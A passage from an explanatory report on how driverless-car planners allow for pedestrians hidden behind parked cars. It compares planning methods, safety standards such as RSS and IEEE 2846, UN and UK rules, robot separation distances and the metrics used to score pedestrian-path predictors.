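The highest pedestrian speed in those simulations, 0.7 m/s, is half the speed of Euro NCAP's child dummy. At a more realistic speed, the capsules would grow at least twice as fast, and the safe plan that always exists may be to stay put. Van der Ploeg, Nyberg and colleagues (2023) make the same objection in *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* to planners that treat the reachable sets of hidden pedestrians as no-go areas, because on a street with many occlusions these areas could block the way completely.

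### Remembering which stretches were empty

Part of this slowness comes from discarding earlier scans. A planner that uses only the latest scan has to assume that a vehicle could come out of any hidden stretch of road at the speed limit, even if the sensors saw that the stretch was empty a second ago. In *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking Occluded Areas*, Wang, Burger and Stiller keep a record of what traffic the hidden areas could still contain.

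Suppose a 20-metre stretch of road is hidden but both of its ends are in view. If nothing has come out after four seconds, any vehicle still inside must have averaged less than 5 m/s. Wang and colleagues apply this reasoning to a grid of position and speed, with cells of 0.2 m by 1 m/s. Each cell stands for a possible vehicle. At every step, the software moves and stretches the cells to cover every position and speed that vehicle could reach by accelerating at up to 3 m/s² or braking at up to 4 m/s². It then deletes any cell that overlaps a part of the road now in view. The planner has to avoid only what the remaining cells could reach.

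A simulation tested whether the method deletes vehicles that are actually there. It placed 1,000 vehicles in hidden stretches, with random positions, speeds and accelerations. In all three road layouts, the remaining cells covered every vehicle that was still hidden.

They then compared driving behaviour with a planner that always assumes the worst. In one test, the car approached a main street at 10 m/s to merge, with a fixed obstacle blocking part of its view. After about 3.5 seconds, the tracker had ruled out nearly all hidden vehicles and the car could go. In the other, a slow vehicle blocked the view at an intersection, and the tracker reached the same point after about 2.5 seconds. In both tests, the car braked less and kept a higher speed than with the worst-case planner, and the guarantee still held.

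The method assumes that hidden vehicles keep to the centre line of their lane, obey a speed limit of 13 m/s and never reverse. It also needs both ends of the hidden stretch to be in view. At the corner of a building, where the hidden road continues out of sight, new vehicles can enter unseen at any time, so the tracker does no better than assuming the worst case.

Wang and colleagues suggest adding pedestrians by tracking more dimensions, but that would probably help little with the child behind the parked car. A hidden car that is moving fast must soon come into view, but a child can stand still between two vehicles for a minute and then reach a run in a step or two. The planner can therefore infer almost nothing about how fast she might come out from her not having appeared yet.

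### Treating the hidden road user as a pursuer

Assuming that the car can't react also causes delay. A planner that avoids the whole reachable set needs a single path that is safe against everything a hidden vehicle might do. But the vehicle will do only one of those things, and the car can respond once the vehicle is in view.

*Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) models the encounter as a pursuit game in which an imagined road user, the pursuer, starts out of view and tries to hit the car. The pursuer always has full information about the car, but the car has none about the pursuer until the pursuer enters its sensors' field of view. Real road users are not trying to hit anyone, but a car that can escape a deliberate attacker can also escape a careless driver with the same speed and acceleration.

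Zhang and Fisac solve the game backwards. They start with the second phase, when the car and the pursuer can observe each other, and find the car's "danger zone", which is every position and speed from which the pursuer could force a collision whatever the car did. They then compute the "forward hidden set" for the first phase, which contains everywhere the pursuer could have reached undetected. The planned path is safe if the forward hidden set never overlaps the danger zone, because the car would then have time to escape whenever the pursuer came out of hiding.

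Tests of the planner used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The simulated car could brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 4 m/s².

- At a blind summit, the car arrived at 30 m/s (67 mph) and had to allow for a stationary obstacle over the brow. It could plan a faster approach than a baseline planner that avoids the full reachable set.
- At a T-junction with a speed limit of 15 m/s, parked trucks hid part of the oncoming lane. In one run a vehicle appeared when the car had only just enough room to stop, but it was outside the danger zone, so the car accelerated through. In another run a vehicle appeared earlier and would have entered the danger zone, so the car stopped and waited. The baseline car always froze before the junction. Over its three-second horizon a hidden vehicle could cover 45 m, so it never found a clear path.
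- On a two-way highway, the car started 10 m behind a truck, with both travelling at 12 m/s. It overtook when the oncoming lane was clear enough and pulled back in when a vehicle appeared early. The baseline car stayed behind the truck.

In the highway test, the car also moved to see more. It first dropped back to get a better view past the truck, then moved into the oncoming lane and held its speed so that it could still return to its place behind the truck. Zhang and Fisac never instructed it to explore. It did so because its planner looks several seconds ahead, and a path that reveals more road allows faster progress later.

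Moving sideways could help on the residential street too. By the first formula, moving half a metre further from the parked cars raises the safe speed from 10.5 to 16.1 mph, because the child has further to run. The car can also detect her sooner, because the distance from which its sensor can detect a child standing just behind the corner of a parked car grows in proportion to the sensor's sideways distance from the row. Moving the sensor from 2 m to 2.5 m away increases the detection distance by 25%. The car can move over only if the oncoming lane leaves room.

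The guarantee covers only one pursuer and assumes that the sensors detect everything in their field of view. The planner can allow for more hidden road users, but only by avoiding their whole reachable sets, which brings the slowness back. This matters outside a school, where a dozen children could be hidden behind a row of cars.

Zhang and Fisac restrict where the car may stop more than passive safety does. They count a stop in the car's own lane as safe, but not a stop in an intersection or an oncoming lane, where others might be unable to avoid the car.

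### Planning for what the sensors will show next

Nyberg and colleagues combine a record of hidden areas with a tree of possible futures. Their method is a form of contingency planning, in which the first part of the plan is the same whatever happens and later parts depend on what the sensors show. Even readings that show nothing new are useful, because if nobody has emerged by the time the car reaches the next point, the hidden area is smaller and the car can keep going.

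The planner generates short stretches of driving from the car's current state, then extends each with further stretches to form branches. It keeps only branches that pass two checks. Under the "hope" condition, the car must not collide with visible traffic that moves as predicted. Under the "prepare" condition, the car must have a fallback at the end of the branch, usually hard braking, that avoids a collision whatever any visible or hidden road user could do. The planner then chooses the branch that gives the smoothest and quickest drive if nobody emerges. If no branch passes, the car carries out the fallback from its previous plan, which the planner has already checked.

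The guarantee thus applies to every future that the model allows, while comfort and speed depend only on the expected one.

Nyberg and colleagues tested the planner only on a simulated single-lane road over a crest, with no pedestrians. The car started at 14 m/s, aimed for 15 m/s and could brake at up to 5 m/s². Its view shrank from 50 m to 15 m as it neared the top. They ran three versions of the planner, both on an empty road and with a stationary car hidden over the crest.

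The version that ignored occlusions kept to its target speed and couldn't stop in time. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, a car at 15 m/s needs 25.5 m to stop, but this one had only 15 m. The second version had a safety filter, which overrides the planner when a hidden object would otherwise make a collision possible. The filter did nothing for two seconds, then braked hard whether or not anything was there. On an empty road, the car then sped up until the filter intervened again. The third version, which used the contingency tree, slowed down early and never needed the filter. To be able to stop within 15 m, it had to slow to about 11.3 m/s (25 mph) by the crest.

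The second and third versions were equally safe in theory, but only the third took precautions as a careful driver would. The filter brakes at 5 m/s², just hard enough to count as collision avoidance under Scanlon and colleagues' threshold, even on an empty road.

### Allowing a small chance of collision

Some planners limit the probability of hitting a hidden person without guaranteeing safety against everything she might do. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) sets a maximum probability of collision, ε. Before the drive, the software simulates the car approaching an occlusion many times from each combination of position and speed, with pedestrians emerging at random, and records how often no collision occurs. During the drive, it looks up this safety probability, Ψ. If Ψ is above 1 − ε, the car continues at its normal speed. If Ψ falls below that, the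 software changes the car's acceleration to raise Ψ again, and raises it faster when the shortfall is larger.

They tested it in CARLA with pedestrians who walked out from behind a parked truck at 1 m/s. For comparison, they ran their own version of the planner by Firoozi and colleagues and a "worst-case" controller that braked whenever there was any hidden risk. Each figure below comes from 50 runs.

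| Start of the run | Method | Runs without a collision | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 m away, 2 m/s | Wang, Jia and colleagues | 98% | 26.9 s |
| | Worst-case braking | 100% | 55.5 s |
| | Firoozi and colleagues | 94% | 38.3 s |
| 120 m away, 6 m/s | Wang, Jia and colleagues | 98% | 23.5 s |
| | Worst-case braking | 98% | 31.4 s |
| | Firoozi and colleagues | 90% | 29.2 s |
| 60 m away, 2 m/s | Wang, Jia and colleagues | 100% | 11.2 s |
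| | Worst-case braking | 98% | 22.6 s |
| | Firoozi and colleagues | 82% | 27.5 s |

The new method took between half and three quarters as long as worst-case braking, with about the same number of collisions. But the collision-free rates of 98% and 100% differ by only one collision in 50 runs, so the test is too small to show which method is safer. The safety target was also low, at 90% or 95% depending on the run, and a car that hit one pedestrian in every 50 such encounters would be intolerable on a real street. The safety probabilities came from simulations with the same pedestrian model as the test, so the looked-up values would be too high on a street where people step out more often or walk faster.

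van der Ploeg and colleagues relax the guarantee in a different way. They treat the reachable set of a hidden person as a cost that the planner weighs against progress, so it can never block the road entirely. In their simulation, a pedestrian walked out from between two parked cars at 0.84 m/s. When the car detected the pedestrian 6.5 m away, it had already cut its speed by 65%, and it stopped to let the pedestrian cross. A planner without this cost was still at full speed when it detected the pedestrian 5 m away, and it swerved past with 0.3 m to spare. However, the planner's assumed top speed for pedestrians was also 0.84 m/s, so the test didn't show how the car would cope with someone faster.

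### What the guarantee covers

The planner with a formal proof got 82% in the comparison by Wang, Jia and colleagues, who explain that some of its collisions happened because its model of the car was not perfectly accurate. The proof could still be correct, because it rules out moving collisions only when the car, the sensors and the people all behave as modelled, and the simulated car didn't. As Mitsch and colleagues write, formal verification "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic".

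A sprinting child can move faster than a planner assumes. Suppose a planner assumes a child's top speed is 1.4 m/s, as in the Euro NCAP test, and the car passes 1.5 m from a parked car at the permitted 27.3 mph. A child appears 10 m ahead. The car is too close to stop, so it plans to get past before she reaches its path, which would work if she moved at 1.4 m/s. But she runs at 2.8 m/s and reaches its path after 0.54 seconds, when the car is still 3.5 m away. Even if the car had started braking as soon as its delay allowed, it would have hit her at about 15 mph. The planner would have followed its rules throughout, and its calculations would not have shown that the speed was unsafe.

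A cyclist on the wrong side of the road breaks the assumption about direction. Wang, Burger and Stiller's tracker assumes that vehicles approach a junction only in lanes that lead towards it, and that they never travel backwards. A cyclist riding against the traffic approaches in a lane that leads away from the junction, where the tracker may not account for a hidden vehicle, however long the view has been blocked. Nyberg and colleagues also use traffic rules to limit their reachable sets, and they promise to avoid only hidden road users who comply with those rules. Firoozi and colleagues' capsules allow for movement in every direction, but a cyclist riding at 5 m/s would outrun a capsule that grows at 0.7 m/s.

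The sensors and tracking software also have to meet the assumptions. A proof about hidden people would not have helped the woman in Tempe, because the radar detected her but the software misclassified her. Nyberg and colleagues suggest also treating a margin around the edge of the visible area as hidden. This would protect against some missed detections there, but not against misclassifying a pedestrian in the middle of the road.

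A designer can cover more behaviour by widening the assumptions, but the car must then drive more slowly. If the planner had to allow for a cyclist coming out from behind the parked car at 15 mph, with the same gap of 1.5 m, the first formula would limit the car to less than 1 mph. A cyclist at 17 mph would reach the car's path before the brakes acted, so the car could not move at all. Standards and laws help determine which actions the designer may leave out.

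Software can at least check during a drive whether the model's assumptions hold. Mitsch and colleagues show how to turn their proofs into monitors that compare the robot's real surroundings with the model. Such a monitor could detect that a child is running faster than the assumed limit and trigger the brakes. But it can measure her speed only after she comes into view, when it may be too late to stop.

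## Reasonably foreseeable actions: what standards and laws require

If a designer leaves an action out of a planner's assumptions, the car won't slow down for it. Regulators and standards bodies don't want each company to make that choice alone, so they try to separate what a person could physically do from what a driver ought to expect, which they usually call "reasonably foreseeable".

A working group at the engineering association IEEE has written a standard on assumptions about reasonably foreseeable actions. In its overview slides, IEEE (2022) pictured a car driving past a pedestrian on the pavement and asked whether a human driver would expect that person to "jump laterally into the road at moment's notice".

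Almost any pedestrian could suddenly run in front of a car. Suppose she is 1.5 m from the car's path and could turn and run at 4.6 m/s, the fastest jaywalker's speed in one study. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds would have to pass her at 3.9 mph or less to be sure of either stopping before it reached her or getting its front past her before she entered its path. On a shopping street, it would have to drive that slowly the whole way. A standard that always required this caution would forbid ordinary driving, but it needs to require it in some situations, or it would excuse a car that ignores a child chasing a ball towards the kerb.

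IEEE defines "reasonably foreseeable" as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This rules out very little, because the definition sets no minimum rate and people run into the road at a measurable rate. In practice, what counts as foreseeable depends on the values a designer assumes for other people's speed, acceleration and response time.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

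The best-known scheme for using such numbers is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). No planner can guarantee that a car will never be in a collision, because a car boxed in by traffic on a motorway can't escape if another car swerves into it. They therefore designed RSS so that a car that obeys its rules never causes a collision.

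RSS gives a minimum gap between a car and a road user ahead of it:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The car behind has speed v_r. In the worst case, it accelerates at rate a for the whole response time ρ, then brakes at b_min, the gentlest braking that counts as a proper response. The road user ahead has speed v_f and brakes no harder than b_max.

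A car travelling at 20 mph behind a cyclist riding at 5 m/s needs a gap of at least 15 m if it responds in 0.5 seconds, accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The car covers up to 4.7 m before braking and up to 12.4 m while braking. The cyclist, braking at no more than 6 m/s², covers at least 2.1 m.

The limit on the cyclist's braking makes little difference here, because the car would need only 2.1 m more if she fell and stopped instantly. The same kind of assumption has a much larger effect at motorway speeds. German rules, which IEEE cites as a precedent, let an automated car assume that the vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s². From 30 m/s, that vehicle needs at least 45 m to stop, so the car behind can follow 45 m closer than if it had to allow for an instant stop.

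RSS has a similar formula for sideways gaps. A situation is dangerous when both the lengthwise and the sideways gap are too short, and each road user must then make a "proper response", usually braking or moving away within the response time. If a collision follows, whoever failed to respond properly is to blame. The model's proof shows that road users don't collide if they all respond properly and their movements stay within the assumed limits. A driver who cuts in too close is to blame for the shortened gap, but the driver behind must still brake. A separate rule requires a car to avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another, even if someone else created the danger.

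For people hidden from view, RSS uses the "exposure time", the first moment at which the car could see them. The car must approach slowly enough that a proper response starting at that moment will prevent a collision, provided that the person moves no faster than a reasonable limit. The resulting speed limit is much like those derived from reachable sets, but it assumes a reasonable running speed instead of the physical maximum.

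Blame under RSS depends heavily on that reasonable speed. In the earlier example, a car passes a parked vehicle at 27.3 mph because its planner assumes that children move at no more than 1.4 m/s, and it hits a child running at 2.8 m/s. With the limit at 1.4 m/s, the car is not to blame, because the child exceeded it. With the limit at 2.8 m/s, the car is to blame for the same collision, because it should have been doing 10.5 mph.

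### Bounds without values

IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022, describes common driving situations and lists, for each, the features of other road users' movement for which a developer must assume a limit. According to the overview slides, the features for a crossing pedestrian include speed, rate of turning and response time. For a pedestrian alongside the car, they include sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time. For road users hidden near an intersection, they include acceleration, braking and rate of turning.

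The standard requires developers to set these limits but doesn't give values. The group reviewed 30 technical documents with measurements of how people move, and found widely varying speeds for pedestrians. The table applies some of these speeds to a person 1.5 m from the car's path, with the same braking and delay as before, and assumes the person reaches the given speed instantly.

| Pedestrian speed in the review | Source of the figure | Highest speed at which the car can stop or get its front past |
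|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | average at a crosswalk without signals | 25 mph |
| 1.8 m/s | average jaywalker, and fastest walk in a laboratory | 20 mph |
| 2.5 m/s | average peak when jogging, in a laboratory | 13 mph |
| 4.0 m/s | fastest jog in a laboratory | 5.5 mph |
| 4.6 m/s | fastest jaywalker in one study | 3.9 mph |
| 12.4 m/s | fastest running jaywalker in another source | none |

The last figure is roughly the top speed of the fastest sprinter on record, so it is probably an error or a deliberate extreme. Even without it, a developer could cite published research to support any speed from walking pace to a normal city speed.

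Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, tried to fill in the values by measurement. They used almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, Germany. The video showed 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. Their software treated each car in turn as the automated one, looked for the situations in the standard and took the highest value it found as the limit. In 4,416 cases of a pedestrian beside a car's path, nobody moved towards the car faster than 0.22 m/s.

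At that speed, a pedestrian takes 6.8 seconds to cover 1.5 m, and a car at 25 mph travels 76 m in that time. A planner using this limit would never slow down for anyone on the pavement. But the situation includes only people whose paths never cross the car's, and anyone who stepped into the road was counted in a different category. The measurement therefore can't show how often a pedestrian on the pavement starts to cross, which is the subject of the working group's example.

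A limit set at the highest value in a sample can also be exceeded often in practice. If the next pedestrian is drawn from the same population, the chance that she exceeds the highest of 4,416 values is about 1 in 4,400, so a fleet that passes 44,000 pedestrians a day would encounter about ten who exceed the limit. The sample had only 73 cyclists, and their highest sideways speed was zero, so a cyclist's swerve round a pothole would count as unforeseeable. Certad and colleagues intend designers to use the limits to set starting conditions for tests and to define a safety envelope, the bounds within which an ADS keeps risk acceptable. Given these weaknesses, the limits are better suited to tests than to setting a car's speed.

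IEEE has since added a recommended practice on choosing the values, IEEE 3321-2024, which IEEE (2025) lists as published in April 2025. It describes ways to pick values for a given situation, update them as the situation develops, and check them against the behaviour they produce in the finished model. Updating should help with the pedestrian on the pavement. A car might start by assuming a low limit on her sideways speed, then raise it if she looks over her shoulder or starts to run. The car can't see such signs from a child hidden behind a van, so the initial value has to be right.

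When the working group last updated IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, an amendment, 2846a-2025, had been approved but not yet published. The amendment's stated scope is nearly identical to the original standard's, so it probably refines the standard without adding the missing numbers. Both documents exclude errors of perception and prediction, such as the misclassification in Tempe.

### The United Nations rules

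In June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules voted for the first global regulations on automated driving systems. There are two because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It takes effect only through national law.

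Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, opened a six-month period for objections. Unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had put the wait at about a month.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, quotes the main driving requirements from the January draft of the global technical regulation. An automated driving system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The system must also detect and respond to relevant objects and events, and try to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. According to Sidley, the draft contains no quantitative performance limits.

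The word "cause" leaves the same question open as RSS does. If a car approaches a school at 17 mph and brakes perfectly when a child runs out, one assessor could say that the child caused the collision and another that the car's speed did. The draft also requires the ADS to be as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", which favours the stricter reading because such a driver slows down before anybody appears. But it forbids unreasonable disruption to traffic too, which limits how slowly a manufacturer can make the car drive.

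Consumer Reports (2026), commenting on the draft for US regulators, accepted the human benchmark as a general idea but called it insufficient without objective criteria. This criticism is fair, because two engineers can agree that a careful driver slows down outside a school but disagree about whether she slows to 20 mph or 10, and the draft gives an assessor no way to decide between them.

An older UN rule, Regulation No. 157 on automated lane-keeping, shows the effect of setting a numerical limit. It requires the car to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. Any laboratory can test this, but the test doesn't cover a child who is running or hidden from view.

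Regulation No. 185 instead relies mainly on a "safety case", a manufacturer's structured argument, with evidence, that its system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also maintain an audited safety management system and report on its cars after they enter service. In a session record on GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's delegate explained that the rules rely more on these requirements than on strict pass/fail tests. The manufacturer thus proposes which actions are foreseeable, and an authority decides whether to accept its reasoning. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, a safety case could become an unreviewed statement by the company about itself.

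Annex 5 of the regulation lists behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals in equal detail, which gives manufacturers a common set of actions to consider. But an entry for a pedestrian who steps into the road would not provide a planner with her speed or how often this happens. The regulation leaves those numbers to the safety case.

There has been debate about how the guidance document that accompanies both rules should cover children. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to clarify understanding of the term "other road user"* would distinguish people who know the traffic rules from those who "cannot be expected to respond predictably", such as children and animals, so the safety case would have to address each group separately. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to add children and animals to safety-revelent object examples* would name children beside the road or underneath the vehicle as objects that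 matter for safety. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 shows why the guidance might mention the space underneath.

Neither proposal would bind a manufacturer, because the guidance explains the rules without adding obligations. It was still a draft in autumn 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for adoption. The regulations also have gaps. In October 2026 the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no provision for assessing them, according to a document list on GlobalAutoRegs. Work on a second phase has begun.

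A 2022 EU regulation covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. The European Transport Safety Council had objected that the tests in the draft regulation dealt mainly with other vehicles and too little with pedestrians and cyclists, even though the rules would apply in cities.

### The careful and competent driver in British law

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must be designed to ensure that authorised vehicles reach a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and that British roads are safer than they would be without these vehicles.

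British courts have long applied almost the same phrase to people. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a person drives carelessly if their driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. The court considers what the driver could be expected to be aware of and anything the driver is shown to have known. The second part would matter in a case like Santa Monica, because a car that has just let a passenger out at a school at drop-off time has information about the street that a passing driver might lack. How courts will apply the idea of knowledge to software is unsettled.

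British courts may also use the Highway Code as evidence of how a person should have driven. For residential streets, rule 152 lists "children running out from between parked vehicles" and car doors opening, among other hazards. Because this advice is published, no company could sensibly argue that a child running out from behind a parked car is unforeseeable in Britain. The rule tells drivers to go slowly and carefully but doesn't give a speed.

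The new standard doesn't yet govern cars on the road. The online glossary *Automated Driving Roles* says the Act has passed but its full authorisation system is not yet in force, and that pilot passenger services have a separate permit scheme. Once the system starts, each authorised vehicle will have a company legally responsible for how it drives. Regulators will be able to fine that company or suspend its authorisation. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to prevent new ones, without assigning blame.

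### Separation distances for robots

Standards for industrial robots do give numbers. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016 whose content is now part of ISO 10218-2:2025, sets out how far a moving arm must stay from a worker if it is to stop before contact:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r

The person walks towards the robot at v_h for the whole time the robot takes to react (T_r) and stop (T_s). The robot moves at v_r until it reacts, then covers a braking distance B. C is the distance part of a body can reach past the sensor before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r are the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

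If the system doesn't measure the worker's speed, the designer must assume she is walking straight towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. This figure comes from ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safety sensors. The standard uses 2.0 m/s for hands and arms at distances up to half a metre.

Suppose that an arm moves towards a worker at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and takes another 0.4 seconds to stop.

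| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's approach | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) | 0.80 m |
| Robot before it reacts | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.4 | 0.20 m |
| Reach past the sensor | about an arm's length | 0.85 m |
| Error in the worker's position | assumed | 0.10 m |
| Error in the robot's position | assumed | 0.05 m |
| Total | | 2.10 m |

The robot must begin stopping when the worker is 2.1 m away. If she runs towards it at 4 m/s, she covers 2 m in the half second before the robot stops, while its arm moves 0.3 m towards her, so she and the arm collide before it stops. To allow for running, the designer would need a distance of 3.3 m, which many factories don't have room for.

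Assuming one fixed walking speed is easier to defend in a factory than on a street, because an employer decides who comes in, can train them and can forbid running, and there are no children. The specification also offers an alternative that requires no assumption about walking speed: the robot may touch people if force and pressure stay below set limits. However, researchers set those limits from tests on adult volunteers, so they are a poor guide to what would hurt a toddler.

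Mobile robots have less precise rules. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires a truck to detect people in its path and stop. Its tests use stationary cylinders to represent a leg and a person lying on the floor. A truck can pass these tests and still hit a worker who steps out from behind a shelf when the truck is too close to stop in time.

ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including those used in the home. It leaves most numerical values to the designer's risk assessment, as well as how to allow for a toddler who crawls up behind a robot as it leaves its charging dock.

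The separation formula assumes that danger ends when the machine stops, but a two-legged robot falls over when it loses power, and one that is 1.7 m tall can land on somebody more than 1.5 m away. ISO has been developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively.

### How far bounded assumptions can be defended

RSS, IEEE 2846 and the robot formula all rely on the premise that a machine which allows for every physically possible action can hardly move. The 3.9 mph limit beside an ordinary pavement supports this, as do the simulated cars that froze at junctions when they avoided whole reachable sets. But this proves only that there must be some limit on the actions a machine allows for. A developer could assume that pedestrians move at walking speed on a main road and at a running child's speed outside a school at drop-off time, and the vehicle could still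 get through the city.

The argument also holds only if a machine may rely on the expectations that people in traffic already have of one another. Adults mostly stay on the pavement, and drivers depend on this. But children break these norms so often that breaking them is the foreseeable behaviour, as Koopman argued about the school in Santa Monica. A designer can set different limits for adults and children, which works for people the car can see and classifies correctly. The car can't tell the age of someone hidden behind a parked car, so on a residential street the limit there has to suit a child.

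RSS includes a sound proof that nobody collides if everyone's movements stay within the limits and everyone responds properly. When the limits are published, companies know in advance what a court or regulator will expect, and a regulator that finds them too lax can tighten them for every manufacturer at once. But neither IEEE 2846 nor Regulation No. 185 currently supplies the limits for pedestrians, so companies choose them and the public seldom learns what they are.

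The conclusion is that a machine that respects the limits has done enough. This is a defensible rule for deciding who pays, but a much weaker design goal, because a child who runs faster than the assumed speed is injured whether or not the car is to blame. Where the girl in Santa Monica chose to cross is relevant to fault, but a harder impact would have been just as dangerous wherever she crossed.

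RSS partly meets this objection by requiring a car to avoid any accident it safely can, even when somebody else created the danger. But that duty begins only after the person has exceeded the limit, when the car can only brake or swerve urgently. If its approach speed was set for a walking adult, it may not have enough room to do either. To protect the child as well, a designer has to consider how badly the child would be hurt if the assumption were wrong, which is similar to the reasoning behind the force limits for a robot arm.

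## Likely actions: intent prediction and what it misses

A standard that assumes one running speed for all pedestrians treats a woman strolling past a shop the same as a boy about to chase a ball. Once people are in view, software can also estimate what each of them will do next, which engineers call intent prediction. This lets a car keep its speed past the many people who are likely to stay on the pavement and slow down for the few who aren't. Intent prediction only works for people who can be observed, so planners need other ways to estimate the chance that someone is hidden.

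### From a track to several possible paths

A predictor starts with the person's track, a list of her recent positions that gives her speed and direction. Some predictors also use her pose, because a forward lean or a lifted heel can come just before a step. Camera software estimates the pose by locating her shoulders, hips and knees. The direction of her head roughly shows where she is looking, though a pedestrian who glances at an approaching car may be about to cross or may have decided to wait. A map adds the kerbs and crosswalks, and the tracks of other road users show who might be in her way.

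A neural network combines these inputs and produces a fixed number of possible paths, often six, each with a probability. For a woman walking towards a crosswalk, it might give 70% to walking on, 20% to stopping at the kerb and 9% to using the crosswalk, leaving 1% for everything else.

Developers train the network on recordings in which they know what each person did next. They commonly correct only the predicted path that came closest to the real one, so the other paths can cover different futures. They also raise the probability of that closest path, so the probabilities come to reflect how often people in similar recordings did each thing. If hardly anybody in the recordings ran into the road, the network may not include running into the road among its six paths.

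### Good scores without the dangerous path

Developers usually score a predictor by its best guess. *Efficient Virtuoso* (2025), a paper on planning paths for driverless cars, defines the two standard distances. If p(t) is the person's real position at time t and p̂ₖ(t) is her position on the predictor's kth path, then over T time steps

minADE = minₖ (1/T) Σₜ |p̂ₖ(t) − p(t)|

minFDE = minₖ |p̂ₖ(T) − p(T)|

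The minimum average displacement error (minADE) is the average distance between the real path and the closest guess. The minimum final displacement error (minFDE) is the distance at the last moment only. The miss rate is the share of cases in which no guess came close enough. For the nuScenes recordings, "close enough" means within 2 m, according to *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025).

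Suppose 1,000 people walk along a pavement, and two of them step into the road. One predictor places all six of its paths along the pavement, at slightly different speeds. Another places five along the pavement and one across the road, so it covers walking speeds a little less finely. The errors in this table are invented but plausible.

| | Six paths along the pavement | Five along the pavement, one across the road |
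|---|---|---|
| Final error for the 998 who stay on the pavement | 0.30 m | 0.35 m |
| Final error for the 2 who step out | 6.0 m | 0.5 m |
| Average minFDE | 0.31 m | 0.35 m |
| Miss rate | 0.2% | 0% |

The predictor that never allows for a step into the road has the better average error. The other has the better miss rate, but only by 0.2 percentage points, which developers could easily overlook. Both measures also count errors of the same size equally, although a forecast 1 m too far from the road does no harm, while one 1 m too far from the car's path can cause a collision to go unpredicted.

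A best-guess score also doesn't depend on the probability the predictor gives that guess. The second predictor would keep its perfect miss rate even if it gave the crossing path a probability of one in a million, but a planner that discards unlikely paths would never use that path.

### A strong predictor on Waymo's test

*Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) describes Waymo's motion-prediction test, which draws on more than 100,000 scenes from six cities. A predictor receives one second of each road user's movement and forecasts the next eight seconds for up to eight of them. In the version that tests interactions, each forecast covers two to eight road users together.

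*Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) reports that the predictor ModeSeq outperformed the other systems in its comparison on the 2025 interaction test. These included Waymo's baseline, an older type of neural network. ModeSeq and the baseline each had six guesses.

| Measure | ModeSeq | Waymo's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| minADE | 0.77 m | 1.91 m |
| minFDE | 1.69 m | 5.03 m |
| Miss rate | 38% | 78% |
| Mean average precision | 0.29 | 0.06 |

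Mean average precision runs from 0 to 1 and, unlike the other measures, accounts for the predictor's confidence in each path. It also separately scores different kinds of movement, such as turning and going straight, so common movements count for less.

ModeSeq is a large improvement, but in more than a third of the scenes none of its six guesses was close enough. This is partly because a guess fails if it is wrong about any one of the road users it covers. ModeSeq's miss rate was 14% on Argoverse 2, a test that scores one road user at a time. Its average final error of 1.69 m is also larger than the 1.5 m gap between a pedestrian and a passing car, but that average includes fast vehicles, so it probably overstates the error for pedestrians.

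The test leaves out several things that matter for precaution. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) lists the data recorded for each road user as type, position, size, heading and velocity. The list doesn't include body cues such as a turned head or a bent knee. Each road user also has a fixed identity and a type, so the predictor never has to handle a track that breaks off or a pedestrian mislabelled as a vehicle. And since the predictor doesn't drive the car, the test penalizes an error that would have led to a collision no more than an equally large one that wouldn't.

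### The crash in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018 made its forecasts from incomplete tracking histories and wrong labels. Its software assigned each detected object a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. The software then generated possible paths from the goal and the object's past positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's class. It assigned no goal to objects it couldn't identify and treated them as stationary.

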